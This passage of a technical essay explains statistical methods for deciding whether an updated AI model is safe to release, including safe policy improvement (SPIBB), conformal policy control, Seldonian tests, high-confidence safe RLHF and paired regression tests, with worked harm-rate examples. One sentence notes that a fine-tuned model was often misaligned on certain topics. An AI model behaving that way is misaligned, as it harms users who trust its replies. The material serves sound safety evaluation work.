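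Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied a stricter version of this guarantee. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all environments that are plausible given the recorded data. This worst-case improvement can't be negative, because the baseline is itself a candidate and its improvement over itself is zero. But solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large cases. Later methods allow a margin $\zeta$ to make the computation practical.

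### What the guarantee leaves out

An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies the guarantee with $\zeta = 0$, so the guarantee doesn't require any improvement. Seldonian algorithms similarly return no new model when there is too little evidence. These methods differ in how often they can prove enough to justify a change.

The guarantee is also relative. Like a change limit, it allows whatever harm the baseline already does.

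Safe policy improvement covers the average across users, so it doesn't protect each user. If the harm rate for 1% of users rises from 20 to 1,020 in 100,000 and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate rises by 10 in 100,000, which is exactly the margin.

If $\delta$ is 5%, the whole release has up to a 5% chance of breaking the limit; $\delta$ is not a share of users. Depending on the paper, this probability is taken over the records that the baseline might have produced or over the environments that could have led to the record it did produce. The guarantee doesn't restrict how far the release could exceed the limit. It also assumes that the future resembles the record, so it may no longer hold if the mix of people using the assistant changes.

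### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents the best-known method, SPIBB. The method models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a chat assistant, the state would be the conversation so far and the action would be the next reply.

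The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the record.
2. Estimate the environment from the same record. If an action led to a certain next state in 30 of 100 cases, its estimated probability is 0.3.
3. Pick a threshold $N$, and treat every state-action pair with fewer observations as uncertain.
4. In each state, give uncertain actions exactly the probability they have under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
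5. Recompute the values, since a change in one state affects the states that lead to it, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In an example with a single state, a common health question, an assistant has three stock answers. The baseline gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The record contains 600 outcomes for the first answer and 300 for the second, but only 4 for the third, because a logging fault lost the rest. Six outcomes were harmful for the first answer (1%), nine for the second (3%) and none for the third. The threshold is 50.

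An ordinary learner would switch entirely to the third answer, which has a perfect record. But an answer that does harm one time in five has a 41% chance of causing no harm in four uses. SPIBB keeps the third answer's probability at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to the first answer, the better of the two answers with enough data.

Let $h$ be the unknown harm rate of the rare third answer. The estimated harm rate is $1.5\% + 0.1h$ under the baseline and $0.9\% + 0.1h$ under the new policy. Because both policies give the third answer equally often, the estimated rate falls by 0.6 percentage points whatever $h$ is, and SPIBB doesn't require an estimate of $h$.

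What remains is the error in the estimates for the well-observed pairs. Laroche and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat V(\pi_c)-\hat V(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of any value, and $\hat V$ is a value estimated from the record. The square-root term allows for estimation error, and shrinks only by half when the threshold quadruples. The bracket is the improvement that the record predicts, which offsets part of the error.

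The method did well in experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 records for each setting, trained a policy on each, and measured the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of runs. On a 25-square grid, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large records contained them only once or twice, and the learned policy favored those that had happened to turn out well. On random environments with a very good baseline, which is the hardest kind to improve safely, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs.

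A looser variant may also reduce the probability of an uncertain action, but not raise it. If one of the third answer's four outcomes had been harmful, the variant would have dropped that answer. This variant has no proof, but it beat the proven version in most of the experiments, except when a random policy had collected the data. The variant benefits from a competent baseline because such a baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions.

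### How much data the proofs need

The thresholds in those experiments were mostly between 5 and 20, but the proofs require far higher ones. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed this on a small benchmark called Wet Chicken, in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall and starts again if it goes over. The benchmark has 25 positions and 5 actions. Choosing actions at random scores 20.7, the baseline in the paper's test of the guarantees scores 29.5, and the best possible policy scores 43.1.

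Scholl and colleagues calculate that SPIBB needs a threshold of 1,832,114 observations per state-action pair to guarantee a score no more than 8 points below the baseline. (Their formula gives closer to 2.1 million for the 5% error probability they state.) The threshold that performed best in their earlier experiments on the same river benchmark was 7, which is hundreds of thousands of times lower than the guarantee requires. Even with two million observations per pair, the guarantee is weak, because the minimum score of 21.5 is barely better than choosing actions at random.

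Scholl and colleagues also found a mistake in a successor method, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019). This method replaced the hard threshold with a sliding scale, allowing larger changes where the data are better. Its proof assumed that uncertainty about the next state-action pair is always less than $1/\gamma$ times the uncertainty about the current one, or about 1.05 times for a discount factor of 0.95.

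This assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose a state has 100 visits and leads to four final states with 25 visits each. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so it is twice as large in the final states. With a discount factor above about 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they never found a case where it held throughout.

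They repaired the method by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the record. The repaired version has a valid proof, but the guaranteed bound is loose. With a million steps of data on the river, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, well above the guaranteed floor of 21.5. A tighter error formula that accounts for how much the outcomes vary raised that average to 35.4 with the same floor. The best performer in the SPIBB family was again a variant without a proof.

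The later paper *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the amount of data needed by removing the term $2^{|S|}$ from the formula. That term is there because an action might lead to any of the states. The paper treats each transition as a chain of two-way questions: did the action lead to state 1, if not, to state 2, and so on. In the square-root term, $8|S|^2|A|^2$ then replaces $2|S||A|2^{|S|}$, so the required data grow with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

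The requirement falls from about 100 million observations per state-action pair to 21 million for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a margin of 0.1 on values of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an error probability of 0.1. A second method in the same paper lowers it further, but still to more than 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. On the grid benchmark, run with practical thresholds, their tightest version started to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB.

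In 2024, *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* allowed policy changes only in densely visited states, which gives bounds that don't grow with the total number of states and actions.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) instead pools data from pairs known to behave alike. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If 20 pairs with 4 observations each share the same probabilities, they have 80 observations between them, enough to pass a threshold of 50. The method also discards actions that cannot be part of the best policy, whatever the unknown probabilities are. Engelen and colleagues report that these techniques together improve data efficiency by multiple orders of magnitude, but they require knowing the shared structure in advance.

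Even so, the developer in the worked example could not realistically collect enough data for the guarantee. Suppose it sorted all conversations into 100 types with three possible replies each, and treated every conversation as a single decision ($\gamma = 0$). For a margin of 10 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the 2023 formula requires about 13 billion observations for each pair of conversation type and reply. The assistant would need 25 years to collect that many, even if every conversation fell under the same pair. The requirement is so large partly because the formula ignores how little rare harms vary. The formula is a worst-case bound, and other statistical tests can require far fewer observations.

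### Why counting fails for language models

Sorting conversations into 100 types was also a generous assumption. SPIBB treats two situations as the same state only if they are identical, and conversations almost never are. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the 10 million conversations the assistant handles in a week. Apart from greetings and a few stock questions, almost every pair of context and reply would have a count of zero or one, which is below the threshold. SPIBB would therefore return the baseline, and the guarantee would hold because the policy had not changed.

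One solution is to count similar situations as partial matches. Laroche and colleagues did this for a simulated helicopter, whose position and velocity are continuous and so never repeat exactly either. Each past observation of the same action counted as one minus its distance from the current state, or zero if it was too far away. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning performed much worse than the baseline. The version with partial counts improved average performance and, with a threshold of at least 8, also improved the worst 10% of runs.

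Distance is useful for a helicopter because nearby positions obey nearly the same physics. Text has no similar measure that is reliable enough for safety. Most measures would treat a "road trip" and a "fishing trip" as similar, yet the fine-tuned model was harmless about the first and often misaligned about the second. A measure that is too broad counts evidence from safe conversations toward dangerous ones, while one that is too narrow resets every count to zero.

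SPIBB also requires the baseline's probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) set out to relax this requirement in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. It is at least no obstacle for a developer, who has both models and can compute how likely each was to write any given reply. High-confidence policy improvement, a method from 2015, used such probabilities to reweight logged outcomes without counting states. Conformal policy control uses them to set how far a candidate may depart from the baseline.

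### Letting the data set the cap

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and an optimized policy that nobody has tested, and deploy a compromise between them. With the baseline as the safe policy and the candidate as the optimized one, the compromise is

$$\pi_B(y\mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_c(y\mid x),\; B\,\pi_b(y\mid x)\big)}{Z_B(x)},$$

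where $Z_B(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the ratio cap from the discussion of change limits. When $B$ is very small the result is the baseline, and when it is very large the result is the candidate. (As with a fixed cap, the effective limit on the ratio is $B/Z_B$.)

A fixed cap of 1.5 kept the harm rate below 30 in 100,000 even in the worst case, where the candidate makes harmful replies as much more likely as the cap allows. Because this usually won't happen, conformal policy control uses the baseline's record to estimate how much harm the compromise would do, and raises the cap as far as the evidence allows.

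The record has to say whether each reply was harmful, and it must be separate from the data used to train the candidate. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if logged reply $i$ was harmful and 0 otherwise. For a given cap, each reply gets a weight that measures how much more often the compromise would have written it:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi_B(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

With $\alpha$ for the harm tolerance, the cap passes if

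$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The extra $w_{\max}$ accounts for the next reply, which nobody has seen yet and which the test assumes will be harmful and have the largest possible weight. The method tries caps from smallest to largest and keeps the last one before the first failure.

With the logging fault repaired, the record for the earlier health question has 600, 300 and 100 outcomes for its three answers. Of these, 6, 9 and 4 were harmful, so the baseline's harm rate is 1.9%. The tolerance is 2.5%. The candidate would give the three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

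| Cap $B$ | Probabilities of the three answers | Estimated harm, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (baseline) | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 2.00% |
| 1 | 0.714, 0.143, 0.143 | 1.85% |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.250 | 2.24% |
| 3 | 0.556, 0.111, 0.333 | 2.55% |
| 4 (candidate) | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 2.79% |

The largest cap that passes is about 2.8. With that cap, the third answer, the most harmful of the three, rises from 10% to 32% of replies, instead of to 40% as it would under the candidate. Without the allowance, the candidate's estimated harm would be 2.4%, within the tolerance. The candidate fails only because 1,000 outcomes are too few. With 10,000 outcomes in the same proportions, the estimate including the allowance would be 2.44%, and the developer could deploy the candidate unchanged.

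In the table, the estimate falls before it rises. Earlier conformal methods, which also calibrate a setting on held-out data, assumed that risk moves in only one direction as the setting changes. Prinster and colleagues could not assume this, so they start at the safe end, try larger caps, and stop at the first failure. A search from the other end might accept a large cap that happened to pass even though smaller ones had failed.

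The method doesn't need contexts to repeat, because it can compute a weight for every reply. It can also allow much larger changes than a fixed cap. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a million labeled conversations, 200 of them harmful, and the weighted harm estimate stays at 20 in 100,000 as the cap rises. The remaining 10 in 100,000 is then enough for an allowance of 100, so some replies could become 100 times as likely, compared with 1.5 times under the fixed cap. The developer would need about 10,000 conversations even to pass the baseline itself, whose weights are all 1.

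Like a fixed cap, the method also limits harms that are missing from the record, which reweighting alone could not reveal.

The system can serve the compromise using the same redrafting that enforces a fixed cap. In the health example, it would accept 88% of the candidate's drafts at a cap of 2.8. It may reject drafts much more often when replies are long, because the two models' probabilities can then differ enormously. The developer can change the tolerance later without retraining either model.

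### What conformal policy control promises

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the deployed policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures how unstable the chosen cap is by bounding the cap's average relative change when one observation in the record replaces another. The term is needed because the method picks the cap after looking at the data, which favors caps whose risk the data happen to understate.

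For rare harms, this term could be much larger than the tolerance. With $\alpha$ at 30 in 100,000, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is almost 1. If swapping one observation moves the cap by 0.1% on average, the bound rises to 130 in 100,000. The cap could easily be less stable than that when the record has only a few harmful conversations, since each one has a large influence on it. According to the paper's abstract, the method enforces the user's declared tolerance, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides unless the cap is very stable.

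This guarantee limits the average result over all the records the developer might have collected, whereas SPIBB limits the chance of a bad result, so this guarantee has no $\delta$. A procedure that produced a harmless model half the time and a model with 60 harmful conversations in 100,000 the other half would average 30 in 100,000 and satisfy the tolerance. A developer making only one release may well prefer a guarantee like SPIBB's.

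The proof also has these conditions:

- The baseline's true harm rate is within the tolerance. If it isn't, the developer has no safe policy to start from.
- The developer can compute the probability of any reply under both models, and each model can produce every reply that the other can. Mixing a little of the baseline into the candidate takes care of the second part.
- Users ask the same kinds of questions as before. Prinster and colleagues say that a shift may require recalibration or a wider margin.
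- The weights are exact. After several rounds of updates, exact weights require a sum over every possible ordering of the data, so in practice the method approximates them. It also estimates $w_{\max}$ from samples.

As with SPIBB, the promise is an average over contexts, so it doesn't show that any particular reply to any particular user is safe.

The experiments are encouraging, but they tested tasks very different from a chat assistant's. In one, a model chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. An artificial constraint made some records off limits. The method held violations to the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell, and the final error was sometimes lower than with no control.

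Another experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens, in a synthetic imitation of molecule design. The model trained repeatedly on its own scored attempts. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method limited violations, and with tolerances above 60% it slightly outperformed uncontrolled training, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

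A medical question-answering test in the same paper looks closer to the worked example, but it didn't involve policy control. Prinster and colleagues used a related method to choose a confidence threshold for deleting doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

The tolerances of 20% and 60% are about 700 and 2,000 times the worked example's 30 in 100,000. At 20%, violations are common enough that a few hundred observations can show how changing the cap affects them, but at 30 in 100,000, that many observations would probably include no harmful conversations.

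## How much testing does a release decision need?

The formulas for safe policy improvement require billions of observations partly because they cover every policy the learner might choose. A developer with a finished candidate only has to show that this one model's harm rate is below the tolerance. That takes somewhere between ten thousand and several hundred thousand conversations, depending mostly on how close the rate is to the tolerance.

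### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general design for such tests. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of harm $g$, which is positive when a model breaks the limit, and an error probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ must then satisfy

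$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

In the worked example, $g$ is the candidate's harm rate minus 30 in 100,000, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to produce a single candidate, preferring one that looks likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
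4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer can keep the baseline.

The split matters because a model chosen for looking safe on some data will look safer on that data than it is, since the selection favors models that were lucky. The second part of the data was not used to choose the model, so an ordinary confidence bound computed from it is valid.

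The user needs to know how to recognize harm in an outcome, but not how harmful any model is. Someone still has to define the harm first, and Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address behavior the user never considered. The paper's 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, also notes that no algorithm can in general guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur.

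One experiment with Seldonian algorithms shows why a penalty during training can't replace a test afterwards. The task was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learner often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial doses with one to five months of data. In another experiment, on the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

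### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer in the worked example tests a candidate on 10,000 conversations and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{n}$ for $n$ conversations. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound

$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 conversations the bound is 30 in 100,000, exactly the tolerance, so the candidate passes. One harmful conversation would have been enough to fail it.

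But good candidates usually fail too. A model as safe as the baseline, with a true rate of 20 in 100,000, passes only about 14% of the time.

A larger test can allow some harmful conversations and still support the same claim. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule of three to any count. After $k$ harmful conversations in $n$, the bound is the rate $p$ at which a count of $k$ or lower would have a 5% chance:

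$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Each row below is a test that a candidate just over the tolerance would pass at most 5% of the time.

| Test conversations | Harmful conversations allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 20 per 100,000 | Chance of passing if true rate is 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 14% | 37% |
| 35,100 | 5 | 30% | 86% |
| 56,600 | 10 | 42% | 97% |
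| 97,000 | 20 | 61% | over 99% |
| 163,000 | 37 | 81% | over 99% |

The developer needs about 163,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of approving a candidate that is as safe as the baseline. This number depends on how far the true rate is from the tolerance. The developer would need about 31,000 conversations at a true rate of 10 in 100,000, and about 700,000 at 25 in 100,000.

The assistant handles 163,000 conversations in under three hours, so prompts are plentiful, but labeling the conversations by hand is slow. At one minute per conversation, a person would need about 2,700 hours to read them all, which is well over a year of full-time work. In practice, an automated judge does most of the labeling, and its errors affect the count.

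A small test is still good at stopping large regressions. If the candidate's true rate were 60 in 100,000, the chance of 10,000 clean conversations would be only 0.25%. But when candidates are closer to the limit, more of the models approved after a small test will break it than after a large one. Suppose half of all candidates have a rate of 20 in 100,000 and half are just over the limit of 30. With the 10,000-conversation test, about 27% of the approved models would break the limit. With 163,000 conversations, the share falls below 6%, although both tests have the same 5% chance of approving a candidate just over the limit.

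Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than any of these tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on that suite can establish only an upper bound of 0.14%, or 143 in 100,000, on the harm rate for similar prompts. Benchmark prompts usually aim to provoke harm, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, where the harm rate could be far lower.

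These calculations also treat every conversation as an independent draw, but ten paraphrases of one question are closer to one draw than to ten. A developer who builds 163,000 test prompts from a few hundred templates therefore has far less evidence than 163,000 independent prompts would provide. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a working release gate for a small model that trains on problems it proposes itself, addresses this problem by counting each family of related items once.

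Direct testing is impractical for very rare harms. To show that a catastrophe occurs in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, the developer would need 30 million conversations without one, which is all of the assistant's traffic for three weeks. Showing that a model is unsafe is sometimes easier. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harmful output, because well-trained models produce it so seldom. The paper's method steers generation toward harmful replies and corrects for the steering, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous. The developer can reject a candidate if the lower bound exceeds the tolerance, but a low lower bound isn't a reason to approve one.

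### How the wrong bound passes a bad model

Thomas and colleagues based their algorithms on Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality, which are both poor choices for counting rare harms. The t-test can understate the uncertainty when harms are rare, while Hoeffding's inequality overstates it because it ignores how little rare events vary.

The t-test's upper bound is the average plus a margin that depends on how much the observations vary. If no test conversation is harmful, the observations don't vary, so the upper bound is zero whether the developer ran ten conversations or 10,000. With one harmful conversation in 10,000, the bound is about 26 in 100,000 and the candidate still passes. As a result, a candidate exactly at the tolerance passes about 20% of the time, although the developer chose an error probability of 5%. With 163,000 conversations, the true error probability falls to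 about 6%.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution, but its margin, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, doesn't shrink for rare events, which have low variance. Even with no harm, the developer would need about 17 million conversations to reduce the margin to 30 in 100,000.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed when it is only approximately so. Relying on such assumptions is often sensible, because stricter methods can need far more data. But they are unnecessary when each conversation is either harmful or not, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is exact and needs 10,000 conversations, compared with 17 million for Hoeffding's. When harm is a score, for instance when severe harms count 50 times as much as mild ones, developers again have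 to choose between making such assumptions and collecting more data.

### High-confidence safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to language models. They started from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that separates helpfulness from harm. People compare pairs of replies twice, once for which is more helpful and once for which is more harmful. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model $r$, and the second trains a cost model $C$. Safe RLHF then looks for the policy that solves

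$$\max_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0,$$

along with a limit on KL divergence from a reference model. Nothing in Safe RLHF accounts for the chance that the average cost looked acceptable by luck.

The high-confidence version sets aside some prompts for a safety test. While training on the rest, it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a threshold $\tau$. The multiple is larger than a single t-test would require, because training checks the same prompts again and again and each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. The trained model then answers the $m$ reserved prompts, and the method returns it only if

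$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores, and $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is the quantile of Student's distribution (about 1.65 for a large test at 95% confidence). If the model fails, the answer is "no solution found".

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Where the cost model rated both methods' replies safe, the reward model scored the high-confidence version's reply higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. GPT-4 compared the two Llama models on 100 new prompts and rated the high-confidence version more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with ties on the rest. So the extra caution didn't reduce helpfulness on these models, and the difference in harm is small enough that it could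 be partly chance.

One experiment tested the guarantee itself by running the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 training prompts. None of the 30 models was unsafe on a large held-out set. By the same arithmetic as before, zero failures in 30 trials gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, just under the 10% that the theorem allows. Even this bound is optimistic, because the trials resampled the same data. All 30 models also passed the safety test. The experiment shows that the pessimistic training produced acceptable models, but it can't show that the test catches unsafe ones, because there weren't any.

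Another experiment, on Llama, tested five increasingly strict thresholds from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the first three but failed at −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. Each setting had only one trial.

The method guarantees an average score from a learned cost model, which is very different from a harm rate. If 99% of replies score −5 and 1% score +50, the average is −4.45, which satisfies a threshold of zero even though 1,000 in every 100,000 replies have very bad scores.

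The zero point is also shakier than it looks. The cost model learns from comparisons, using the formula

$$\Pr(y^+\text{ is more harmful than }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-))}}.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out, so a score of zero need not mark the boundary between harmful and harmless. A developer would have to find that boundary by checking scores against labeled replies.

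Like the guarantees for safe policy improvement, this guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts doesn't change. The procedure is more useful than the guarantee for the worked example. A developer could keep the pessimistic training and replace the final t-test on cost scores with an exact test on harmful conversations.

### Comparing the old and new models on the same prompts

A developer can also give both models the same prompts and look at where they differ. Prompts on which both models are safe, or both are harmful, carry no information about which is worse. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the candidate is harmful, and $c$ the number where only the baseline is. If the two models were equally harmful, each of these $b+c$ prompts would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of $b$ or more on the candidate's side is

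$$\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\,2^{-(b+c)}.$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to rank production models by how often they generate malicious content.

Suppose the baseline responds harmfully to 70 of 10,000 difficult prompts and the candidate to 90. If each model was tested on a separate set of prompts, the difference could easily be chance, since two equally safe models would show an increase at least this large about 6% of the time. But if both models answered the same prompts and shared 60 failures, then 30 of the candidate's failures are new and only 10 of the baseline's are fixed. Equally safe models would produce an increase at least this uneven only about 0.1% of the time.

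Pairing helps much less when the models fail on different prompts. Suppose the developer wants to show that the candidate's harm rate is at most 10 in 100,000 above the baseline's, and both models have a true rate of 20 in 100,000. If the models share no failures, the developer needs roughly 290,000 conversations for an 80% chance of showing this. That falls to about 163,000 if they share half of their failures, and about 100,000 if they share three quarters. A small update probably shares many failures with its predecessor, but a model from a new training run may not.

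A developer also has to decide whether to require evidence that an update is acceptably safe or to release it unless the data show that it is worse. Many regression checks take the second approach. In the worked example, a candidate that produces 60 harmful conversations per 100,000 would produce about 6 in a test of 10,000, compared with 2 from the baseline. Equally safe models would produce a split at least this unfavorable to the candidate 14% of the time, so a regression check of this kind would let the candidate through. The Seldonian test would block it at the first harmful conversation. A paired test needs roughly 30,000 conversations to catch a regression of this size 80% of the time. Running fewer makes the release rule more permissive, even if the developer didn't intend that.

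The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* releases a model only if an exact paired test at the 5% significance level shows an improvement, and it counts any unmeasured check as a failure. It also caps the loss of accuracy on each earlier release's test suite at five percentage points. That limit may be acceptable for exam questions, but the same limit for harmful replies would allow 5,000 more per 100,000 replies.

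*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) presents a paired review for models that serve the public. The developer fixes a set of safety prompts in advance, declares which judge will label the replies, and runs an exact paired test. The outcome is release, block or escalate. An audit card records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how sensitive the result is to the choice of test, and a comparison with human labels.

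Han and colleagues tried 12 different judges on 10 pairs of models, and the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 verdicts. Switching to another paired test gave the same verdict in 95 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered far more. Depending on the pair, the number of judges that blocked the update ranged from none to 11 of 12. With at most 11 blocks per pair, the 56 blocks must cover at least six pairs, so the judges disagreed on at least six of the ten updates. A developer who gets a release verdict from one judge and a block from another has good reason to escalate to human reviewers.

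Random variation in the replies also weakens a paired test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. A single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and using three replies raised that to 95%.

If an update makes a model worse on 20 of 1,000 test prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, perfect labels would show the update doing worse on 20 prompts and better on none. If each single reply has a 7.5% chance of differing from the model's usual behavior, the expected result is about 85 worse and 68 better. Two equal models would produce a split at least this unfavorable to the update about 10% of the time. Sampling several replies per prompt would reduce this noise. To estimate a harm rate in real traffic, though, the developer should use the same effort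 to sample more conversations, since users also get one reply at a time.

### Several limits at once

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual proposal without experiments, proposes a separate cap on the probability of each severe harm. Each cap would have to hold for every affected group, because an average can hide harm to one of them. A favorable result elsewhere could not offset a violation. The proposal also calls for reporting the share of requests whose outcome changed between versions, such as from refusing to answering. Reviewers could then inspect those requests, but this comparison misses harmful changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

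*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) studies rules under which the developer keeps the old model unless the new one does no worse on every slice of the test data. Its simulations compare rules on 1, 8 and 32 slices, with 512 examples per slice and a target of at most 5% harmful releases.

If a candidate must pass every test, extra tests don't increase the chance of a harmful release, because a candidate that breaks a limit must still pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. But extra tests do reject more safe candidates. A safe model with an 80% chance of passing on each of eight independent slices passes all eight only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 97% on each slice, and therefore many more conversations. A slice of 512 conversations is small for this purpose. Even with no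 harmful replies, it gives an upper bound of nearly 600 in 100,000.

### Choosing among many candidates

Testing several candidates and releasing any that passes has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints that are all just over the tolerance, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

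The developer then releases a model that breaks the limit, even though its test result looks acceptable on its own. Retraining after a "no solution found" result and testing again on the same conversations has a similar effect, as does repeatedly checking a running count until it happens to look good.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each has to pass at 0.5% instead of 5%. A clean test then requires about 17,700 conversations, up from 10,000. To have an 80% chance of approving a candidate with a failure rate of 20 in 100,000, the developer needs about 319,000 conversations, up from 163,000. The other remedy is the Seldonian split, in which the developer uses the first part of the data to pick one candidate and tests only that candidate on the second part.

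Both work badly when there are thousands of candidates and the differences are small compared with the noise. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, developed an alternative for this case. Their method handles one goal, such as keeping users, and several guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse than the baseline by more than a set proportion. It uses the same data to choose and to test:

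1. For each candidate policy, compute a lower confidence bound on its result for every guardrail and take the worst one.
2. Add random noise to that number and to the passing mark, and keep the candidate if it still passes. Stop after a set number of survivors (ten in the experiments).
3. Compute joint bounds for the survivors, at a slightly stricter error probability, so that all the bounds hold together.
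4. Among the survivors that satisfy every guardrail, pick the one with the best estimated goal. If there are none, keep the baseline.

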